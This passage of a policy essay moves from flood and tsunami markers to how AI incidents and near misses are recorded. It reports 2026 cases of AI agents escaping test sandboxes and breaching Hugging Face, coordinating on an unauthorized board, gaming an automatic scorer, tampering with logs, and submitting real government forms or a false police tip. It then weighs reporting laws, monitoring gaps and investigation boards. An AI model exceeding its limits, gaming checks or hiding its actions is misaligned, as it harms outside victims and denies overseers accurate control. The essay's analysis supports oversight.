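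Aneyoshi's stone differs from many others because it gives an instruction, "Do not build below this point," that works like a planning rule. Anyone can follow it without understanding tsunamis, whereas readers of a stone that lists the dead must work out for themselves what to do. But Aneyoshi became famous because the advice worked there, so it may not be typical. Its families might also have stayed on the hill without a stone, because the hamlet was tiny and they had lost nearly everyone twice in 37 years.

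Flood marks on buildings raise the same problem of cause and effect. In *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 entries from original sources, mostly chronicles, letters and legal records written at the time. They identified 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343, four of them of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Only the Magdalena Flood, which struck Germany in July 1342, survived in public memory.

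Kiss and colleagues suggest that flood marks may explain why the Magdalena Flood is better remembered than other floods. After it, German towns put up many marks and plaques on the walls of prominent buildings, the first time they had done so on that scale. Nobody in Prague put up a mark for the flood of February 1342, although it destroyed two-thirds of the city's stone bridge. Kiss and colleagues also suggest that chroniclers may have made one catastrophe more famous by retelling it, and that people may have seen the later floods as a continuation of the same disaster. Archives have also survived unevenly.

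The size of the Magdalena Flood also complicates the explanation. Researchers have usually considered it the largest in Central Europe in a thousand years. People are more likely to mark a flood that does terrible damage, and more likely to remember it even without a mark. With only one remembered flood among 16, researchers can't separate these influences. A fairer test would compare neighboring towns that suffered equally from the same flood, but where only some put up marks.

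The lessons of a flood can survive in what people rebuild, even after the flood itself is forgotten. When Prague replaced its broken bridge, the builders of what is now the Charles Bridge gave it higher, wider arches and pointed piers to break up ice, and raised the riverbanks by up to 9 meters. Strasbourg strengthened its walls against floods. The flood marks kept one disaster in public memory, but memory alone would not have protected a bridge. The Prague flood was also one of those covered in the study of Czech villages, whose founders soon went back to building near the water.

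### Can ritual replace action?

Survivors in Bhopal fear that the state will build a memorial in place of a cleanup. The fear is reasonable. A ceremony costs little and can be finished on a known date, while cleaning groundwater may take decades and show few results before the next election. People at a company that has held a moving ceremony may also feel they have dealt with an accident when they still work the same way as before. How often this happens is unknown.

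Anniversaries can also make action more likely. Reporters came to Bhopal for the anniversary, and Yadav promised that day to extend medical help to survivors' children who needed treatment. In Washington, the senators negotiating the new rules on aircraft tracking announced their compromise at an event organized by the victims' families. Relatives are often the only people with both a strong reason to keep asking for action and the freedom to ask in public, but they can't do so indefinitely, as the climbers at the JAL site know.

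An organization could use part of each anniversary to review the recommendations made after the accident. Managers would read out which ones were still in force and explain why they had dropped any others. NASA could have done this every January after Challenger. By the late 1990s, staff would have been hearing each year that the headquarters safety office still lacked the authority the Rogers Commission had asked for. These reminders might not have persuaded anyone to fix the problem, but they would have made it harder to overlook.

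### How to measure an effect

Organizations that run memorials usually count visitors or describe how they felt. To find out whether memorials change behavior, they would need to decide in advance which behavior to measure, then compare visitors with similar people who had not visited.

| Practice | Outcome to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Day of Remembrance | Formal dissents and safety concerns in the following weeks | Centers that hold a safety discussion and centers that hold only a ceremony |
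| JAL's Safety Promotion Center | Safety reports filed, and mistakes caught in a test | Recruits who visit early and recruits who visit late, chosen by lot |
| Remember Bhopal Museum | Whether visitors can name a missing safeguard months later | Similar people who have not yet visited |
| Tsunami stones and flood marks | New homes built below the line | Nearby places with the same hazard and no marker |

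JAL could run the simplest study because it already trains recruits in groups. To use invented figures, suppose it hires 2,000 people and sends a randomly chosen half to the center six months before the others. If visiting raises the share who file a safety report in that time from 10% to 14%, a standard test would detect the difference about four times in five. The airline would still have to read the reports, since a higher count alone can mislead.

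A test of the technical lesson would have to measure more than attitudes. Some months after one group of mechanics had seen the bulkhead, JAL could have them and a group still waiting to visit inspect a practice repair that departed from its drawing in one small way, as the bulkhead repair did. If the first group found the fault more often, JAL would have evidence that they had learned something they could use from the wreckage. The test would take nothing away from the families, because both groups would eventually visit.

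## What happens to the record of an AI near miss today?

Japan Airlines can show its recruits the bulkhead that failed in 1985. An AI model that gets out of control during a test and does little damage leaves only computer logs, and the company that built it usually holds all of them. In 2026 several AI companies announced that their models had broken into real organizations during tests. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI that September, notes that the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies that the models had attacked. Some places already had laws on reporting such incidents, but those laws had not brought these cases to light.

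### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed test environment that it was not supposed to leave. Some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by July 16, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

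OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using a message board OpenAI had not authorized. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

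The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice over gaps in the data. They could study transcripts, the running logs of what each agent wrote and did, but they could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. Three people could not read all the transcripts, so they relied on other OpenAI models, including one that had played a minor part in the breach. Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum, quoted an example from the full report where this went wrong. One of these models summarized a plainly malicious act by an agent without making clear that the act was deceptive, and a second model then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The computing for this work would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, which OpenAI covered.

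OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It defined July 7 to 13 as the relevant period, although some LessWrong readers objected that the agents' activity had started earlier and continued later. They also complained that the researchers had only seven questions to answer, and that these did not cover why the behavior arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact the report. In the copy that beSpacific (2026) posted, the researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One critic replied that the researchers' access to the next incident would still depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

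None of this suggests that the three researchers held anything back, and several of the critics praised their work. But an NTSB investigator can subpoena evidence and pursue any lead, while these researchers had only the access that OpenAI granted. The largest gap in their account is the cause of the misbehavior. In July, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. METR wanted to know what "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers can't determine that from an account of one week's events, especially if nobody is allowed to run the model again.

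### Months without anyone noticing

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to check its own records. On July 30 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The company found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch included a record of a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

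Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

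On July 18, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this 72 days later, in late September, and the police, who heard about it in early October, criticized the delay. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, lists other long delays. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is over 80. As a seller of security services, he has some interest in a high figure, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands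 of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

These delays have a different cause from the ones in aviation. When a pilot misunderstands a controller and nothing happens, the event may survive only in the pilot's memory. An AI agent's mistake is usually in the transcript from the moment it happens, often with the model's written reasoning beside it, but no person has read it. Spending five minutes on each of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts would take one person almost six years of full-time work, so companies use other models to read them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that they relied on AI almost entirely to monitor models during tests. Such monitoring resembles the software airlines run on flight recordings, which finds only the kinds of events it was set up to find.

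Staff can also misread the evidence. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Flores describes an escape by ROME, an agent built at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught the activity, and the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. They reported it as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and the press overlooked it for months.

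### Which events the law covers

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Much the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
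| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer learns of it | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Yearly anonymized summary | Yearly report | No routine publication |
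| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only as background to a serious incident, under the code |

GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The wording of the law, SB 53, helps explain why. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident it lists require a death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been killed or hurt in the breach. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

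The remaining kind comes closest because it doesn't require any harm. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did try to tamper with logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But officials could reasonably answer that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that cheating on a test is poor evidence of an approaching catastrophe. Someone else could just as reasonably be alarmed that so many agents coordinated for days without their developer noticing. Because the rule leaves so much to judgment, a company can easily interpret it in its own favor.

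A threshold of deaths and injuries spares officials many trivial reports, but it excludes nearly every near miss, since an event that kills or injures someone is not a near miss. A similar rule for airlines in 1974 would have covered the crash of TWA 514 but not the United flight that had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier.

The deadlines in both state laws start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for problems won't miss a deadline for an incident it never finds. Even if the false police tip had been serious enough to require a report, the 72 days it went undetected would not have counted toward the deadline. Punishing a company for not reporting what it didn't know would be unfair, but the rule gives companies no reason to read their transcripts sooner.

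OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. According to GovAI, EU rules don't require an independent investigation after such a notice, or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. So even when a developer reports an incident on time, other developers may learn nothing from it.

A federal bill called FRONTIER would require incident reports across the United States and override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post from July. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so, Hoefer reports.

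### Federal guidance on near misses

On October 16, 2026, the day after news of Michael's assignment, three US agencies published detailed advice for companies that train or test advanced agents. They were the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Following the practice of the Trump administration, they call AI "super intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains two definitions:

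- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

An event counts as a control incident if the agent crossed a boundary, while California's reporting requirement depends mostly on whether anyone was hurt. Hoefer thinks the 20 visa applications look a lot like a control incident, but California's law would almost certainly not require anyone to report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects and includes events that could have caused harm but did not, so by that standard the applications were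 at most a near miss. The same paper noted that no definition of an AI incident was generally accepted by July 2025, and anyone who wants to count incidents needs one.

The agencies' definition allows earlier warnings than one based on harm. If an agent finds a hole in its sandbox and a monitor stops it from getting out, that is a control near miss, even though nobody outside could have noticed. But the word "significant" in the definition is open to interpretation. The agencies ask each company to set its own severity criteria and list a scoring system as future work, so for now two companies could classify the same event differently.

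They also exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. They treat these as instructed because the agent was following somebody's orders. This helps developers, since a model that obeys the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that breaks out unprompted. The TechRadar piece objects that the distinction matters much less to the victim, and criticizes the agencies for writing for the companies running the tests and giving no guidance to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

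National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the advice on evidence, which deals with several problems that the Hugging Face investigators ran into. A company should preserve whatever an investigation needs, including the model itself, earlier saved versions of it, the test environment and records of actions that the safeguards blocked. Its logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The cross-check would have helped the researchers at OpenAI, who mostly used models closely related to the ones they were investigating.

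The agencies want companies to find the root cause before they resume work. They suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would now catch it, then writing an after-action report. They also warn that if the incident happened during training, a careless repair could reinforce the behavior in the model or teach it to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect, a danger that has no real equivalent in aviation.

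A company should first tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and give them timelines and transcripts. It should also make any reports the law requires. After that, it can voluntarily send NIST and the NSA an account of the incident or near miss. The account should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage.

All ten practices are voluntary. National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which would give them some force in lawsuits and insurance contracts. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also planning a group in which organizations would exchange lessons about AI incidents, and it intends to study what information they need to share. The agencies have not promised to publish any of the near-miss reports they receive.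 If they don't share the reports, officials will be better able to see patterns, but engineers at other companies won't get a warning.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Part of the industry had already proposed a way to share lessons directly. On August 4 the Linux Foundation requested comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco and others had drafted the proposal for the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 member organizations. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that keep failing, and issue recommendations. The drafters also want it to publish tests and settings that other companies could use immediately, so that they could apply a lesson sooner than they could from a written report.

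According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. They would then have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security constraints. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, do not belong to the alliance.

The Linux Foundation cites ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, as a model for SAFE. In the CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares the two systems. He once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another transmission had blocked part of the controller's instruction, and he reported himself to ASRS. He trusted the system because NASA is a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish him. SAFE has no such intermediary.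 Its participants would run it, and governments could attend only as observers. The foundation says no single company would control the findings, but companies, rather than a public body, would still run the system.

SAFE also can't offer the limited protection from penalties that pilots get, because only a government can waive its own penalties. In his comment on the article, Flores doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies that protection after the summer's disclosures. He also pointed out that controllers can see an airplane on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything, while nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view. A company that expects nobody to find out therefore gains little from a promise of leniency. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

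He also wants the exchange to make lessons public by default, as ASRS does, with narrow, reviewable exceptions that expire. The draft allows publication where safety permits but doesn't make it the default. He warns that a company could treat its own embarrassment as a safety risk if it is the only judge.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. After NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of pilots could still have written it. Only a handful of companies run hundreds of advanced agents at once, so readers could often guess whose model an anonymous report described. SAFE could reduce this risk by combining several cases into one bulletin, but the bulletin would lose the details that make a case recognizable.

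The largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how much they use it. The agreement didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026, though outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever used it to share a relevant warning.

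### Databases that depend on the news

Anyone can search several public collections of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose founder argued that intelligent systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies repeat the same mistakes. Kletz said something similar about chemical companies. The founder also took aviation as the example to follow.

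The databases are weakest at supplying the cases a lesson library needs. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, found that they rely mainly on news stories and other public reports. Reporters write about harm that somebody has noticed, so the databases seldom include near misses inside companies. In the spring of 2026, nobody could have added Anthropic's January break-in from news reports, because the company itself had not yet found it. The counts also reflect how open companies are, since a developer that searches its logs and publishes the results will appear more often than one that never looks.

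Automation can widen coverage, but it also makes the record harder to interpret. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize events. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers research in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail and cheating when put under pressure in simulations, and notes that no real-world harm occurred. The finding is worth recording, but researchers set up those situations on purpose. A count that mixes such experiments with cases in which agents reached real systems can't show how often safeguards fail in practice.

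### GovAI's proposals and the fear of candor

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for changing the state and EU rules:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish reliably which agent did what.
5. Specify the data that developers must preserve.
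6. Try out safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second would have made the most difference in 2026, because most of the known incidents happened during tests. The last would add a duty to respond to warnings, which ASRS lacks. The first needs more detail to be workable. If thousands of minor escapes occur in a summer, a duty to report each one could overwhelm officials. Companies could instead send brief monthly counts of minor cases and full reports only on those where a single safeguard, or luck, had prevented serious harm. The independent investigations also need someone to conduct them, and some members of Congress want a permanent federal body to do it.

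Lawyers worry mainly about the safe harbor. A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. National Law Review observes that the October guidance doesn't mention legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. The Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible advice for a client, but it may keep engineers elsewhere from ever seeing the report.

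IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests a kind of bond for voluntary systems. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually as long as they participated in good faith, so staying silent would cost them money.

Broad legal protection for incident reports would be unfair to victims. Hugging Face did nothing to bring on the attack, and it should not lose the right to compensation because OpenAI filed a report. The law on airline crashes offers a narrower model. It keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits but allows its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could likewise protect a company's own analysis of its mistakes while leaving the logs available as evidence. Companies would still take some risk by being frank. But if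 legislators also adopted GovAI's rule on preserving data, a company could not legally destroy its logs to avoid that risk.

The other objection is that a detailed report could teach attackers, or future models, how to repeat the break-in. This is a good reason to delay publishing some details, but a weaker reason to withhold the lesson. Under the October guidance, companies should fix any vulnerability that an agent exploited or report it to whoever can. Once that is done, most of the technical danger has passed, and a short account can leave out the method. For example, the TechRadar piece mentions that the models in Anthropic's tests had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner. Other developers could have learned a good deal from that fact alone.

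## Would a standing investigation board work for AI?

In the fall of 2026, members of Congress proposed two permanent boards that could carry out the independent investigations GovAI recommends. The United States had already tried a similar board for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) began work in 2022 and published three reports before the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

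### What the Cyber Safety Review Board left behind

President Biden created the CSRB by executive order in May 2021, after Russian hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to spy on federal agencies. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modeled on the NTSB. Its author, Jeff Greene, led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board. A president can't grant subpoena power or allocate money without Congress, so the board had neither. According to ProPublica, the board had 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government and seven from the private sector, and no full-time staff. The chair was a senior official of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the board, and the vice chair was a Google executive.

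Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but it never reviewed that attack. DHS leaders had it review a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a program that runs on millions of computers, instead, and said that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. ProPublica later revealed that Microsoft had long known about a flaw the SolarWinds hackers used and had refused to fix it. None of the reports on SolarWinds drew on an interview with the whistleblower who exposed this. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited other weaknesses at Microsoft to read senior officials' email. Senator Ron Wyden thought that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 attack. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have found the weaknesses exploited in 2023.

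The public record now makes it easy to overlook that the board never reviewed SolarWinds. GAO found in a draft report that the board had not done what Biden ordered. After DHS objected, the auditors accepted the Log4j report and a secret White House review, which they had not seen, as a substitute. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. By May 2025, four senators had listed SolarWinds among the board's investigations in a letter, reproduced in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). One of them, Wyden, had complained the year before that the review never happened.

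The board's lack of subpoena power did less visible harm. Microsoft cooperated with the board's third review, which covered the 2023 attack. The board blamed a "cascade of security failures" at the company, and Microsoft's chief executive told all staff to put security first. But the board could not compel Microsoft to disclose anything it preferred to withhold. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, testified at a Senate hearing that the real answers are often about three layers deeper than what companies provide (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

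Because the board relied on volunteers from the industry, members often had to step aside. Three private-sector members, including the vice chair, took no part in the Microsoft review, and three government members gave up their seats to colleagues. Even so, Microsoft's president complained that the board included his competitors. The volunteers also went back to their own jobs after each report. Greene suggests that the support staff should have spent the time between reviews tracking recommendations and looking for trends, as the NTSB's staff do, which would have made remembering old cases part of their job.

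On January 20, 2025, the acting head of DHS dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to ending "the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The CSRB was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. The board's three completed reports survive, but its members dispersed without publishing any findings on Salt Typhoon. A DHS official said the board would return "at the right time", Total Telecom reports. By September, the administration had left Biden's order in force but had appointed nobody.

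### Two bills for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on September 24, 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board much like the NTSB. The president would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation, for five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, but it would not assign fault or liability.

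The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also run a voluntary near-miss reporting system that removes names. Individuals could use it as well as organizations, so an engineer could report an event that their employer had chosen not to disclose. The bill focuses on attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it would clearly cover an agent that broke into a power company. It is less clear whether it would cover the false police tip or the visa applications that Anthropic's models submitted, since neither was a hack in the usual sense.

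On November 18 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. This board could not regulate anyone or assign liability either. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Press accounts mention rules on access to information but not subpoenas.

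The bills appear to be separate proposals rather than House and Senate versions of one text, and they differ most over where to put the board. DHS also ran the CSRB through CISA, which Greene calls perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. During the Salt Typhoon attacks, victims worried that what they told CISA when asking for help would reach the board. Greene spent months assuring them that it would not, and was astonished that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators. The ROOT CAUSE Act risks the same problem, and CISA is now less equipped to run a board. It had about 1,000 fewer employees in May 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*.

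Neither bill seems to have reached a committee vote by early December. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Markey's prospects should improve then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Placing a board in any one department could set off a similar dispute. President Trump could also veto a bill.

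### How far the aviation comparison holds

The closest thing to wreckage in an AI incident is the model itself, a file of numbers called weights that determine how it behaves. Weights are better evidence than metal in one way, because a copy is identical to the original and doesn't corrode. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fit on a two-terabyte drive, whereas the NTSB needed a hangar for the wreckage of TWA Flight 800. But a developer can delete the file in seconds, or update the model and keep selling it under the same name. Encrypting the file, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, contains a dangerous system but leaves it usable as long as somebody keeps the key. A board would need the power to make a company keep both the weights and the key.

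AI investigators could rerun a model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, which aviation investigators can't do with a crash. This could make AI investigations better at establishing causes. Replays would still be imperfect, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can change what an agent does later. If an agent leaves its sandbox in one run out of 1,000 on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't leave in any of 1,000 replays. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The websites that the agent visited may also have changed, and if hundreds of agents influenced one another, investigators would have to replay the whole group.

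Greene also points out that a crash is over when investigators arrive, while a cyberattack may still be going on. He thinks a board should wait until the victims have contained the attack, since questions from investigators would distract them. A developer can usually stop its own agents sooner than a company can expel foreign hackers, so the delay after an AI incident might be short. A board could reasonably postpone its interviews, but because people cleaning up after an attack often wipe or rebuild machines, it would have to order everyone to preserve evidence on the first day.

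Expertise is harder to find than in aviation, because the people who know most about how an advanced model behaves tend to work for its developer or a competitor. A board could have them help establish the facts but exclude them from the analysis, as the NTSB does with Boeing's engineers. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity researcher at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the Senate committee that a board with no potential conflicts of interest would know too little to be useful. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. The core would remember earlier cases, so this arrangement would preserve more knowledge than the CSRB's did.

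Secrecy would limit what an AI board could publish. A full docket might reveal trade secrets, a method of attack or intelligence about a foreign government. Wheeler wanted to keep classified information out of the CSRB's investigations. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that this was possible in cases involving national defense. Wheeler answered that businesses need to know what to repair, and that by then foreign adversaries already know how the attack worked. Her answer is good for an ordinary software flaw but weaker for a technique that makes many current models misbehave. A board could publish the main facts at once and keep the dangerous details in a sealed file with a release date. It would have to review the file on that date, or the file would stay sealed through neglect.

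A lesson can also become outdated before the board publishes it. A developer may replace a model twice in the time an NTSB investigation takes. The CSRB was quicker, reporting in March 2024 on an intrusion from the previous summer. Speed matters most for findings about one model's quirks, and a board could issue those as urgent recommendations within weeks. Findings about how companies work should stay useful much longer. The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online could happen with any model. ICI's lesson about closed valves still applied after 39 years because it did not depend on what was in the pipe.

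### The case for a board

Markey argues that the public can't depend on companies with "little incentive to disclose their failures" to explain them. Johnson notes that even when AI companies let in outside researchers, the companies control the scope, terms and time frames of the work. A board with subpoena power could keep investigating the cause after the company had lost interest. Unlike the CSRB, it could also choose its own cases. When the government decided what the CSRB would review, it passed over the case that might have embarrassed it most.

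Wheeler wanted a public body to keep a shared history of cyber incidents. Companies publish many of the most important reports themselves, after their lawyers have checked them, and can later take them down. She told the senators that "corporate resources disappear on a corporate timeline". She contrasted aviation, which accumulates knowledge openly, with cybersecurity, which has "an oral tradition, at best". An AI company's blog post about an escaped agent could also disappear if another firm bought the company or its lawyers changed their minds.

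Blumenthal pointed out that many of the NTSB's recommendations go unfulfilled. Herr proposed requiring two or three federal agencies to consider a cyber board's reports, but warned that the board's audience would be much wider than the FAA. An AI board would have an easier task in this respect, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. It could write to each of them by name and publish the replies, but it would have more trouble reaching the many firms that build agents on top of those models.

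### The case for leaving it to others

Robert Silvers, who chaired the CSRB, told ProPublica that a new agency with professional staff would be "exceedingly expensive", take years to build and draw scarce experts away from other government work. His point about experts is strong, since AI companies can pay far more than the government. The cost depends on how many cases the board takes. The Chemical Safety Board, which takes only a few, spends about $14 million a year. In 2023 Silvers's own department proposed a law to give the CSRB full-time staff, dedicated funding and limited subpoena power, but a year later the proposal had no sponsor.

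Industry has objected mainly to subpoenas and duplicated effort. John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, told the Senate committee that subpoenas would put CISA in a more adversarial position with companies that now share information willingly. He also thought Congress should first see what a new law on reporting cyber incidents produced. Herr replied that such reports are like the labels on a folder, while an investigation supplies the contents. Miller's worry about trust is a reason to keep a board out of CISA, but it doesn't show that subpoenas are unnecessary.

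Unlike an investigation board, a regulator could stop a dangerous system. Under a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, developers would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were in a test and used an unreleased model.

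Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the NSA to review powerful models before their release. He said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a review might prevent some incidents, which neither board could do. But if a model that had passed review broke out, the NSA would have to examine its own decision, as the FAA had to with the helicopter route at Reagan National.

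Government AI institutes have the same conflict if they tested the model, but they may be the best source of staff because they already employ people who know how to provoke and measure bad behavior. In July the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. NIST's director, the commerce secretary and CISA's director would each choose at least one member. That board would be close to technical experts, but also to the officials whose testing it might need to criticize. An independent board could borrow the experts while keeping control of the conclusions.

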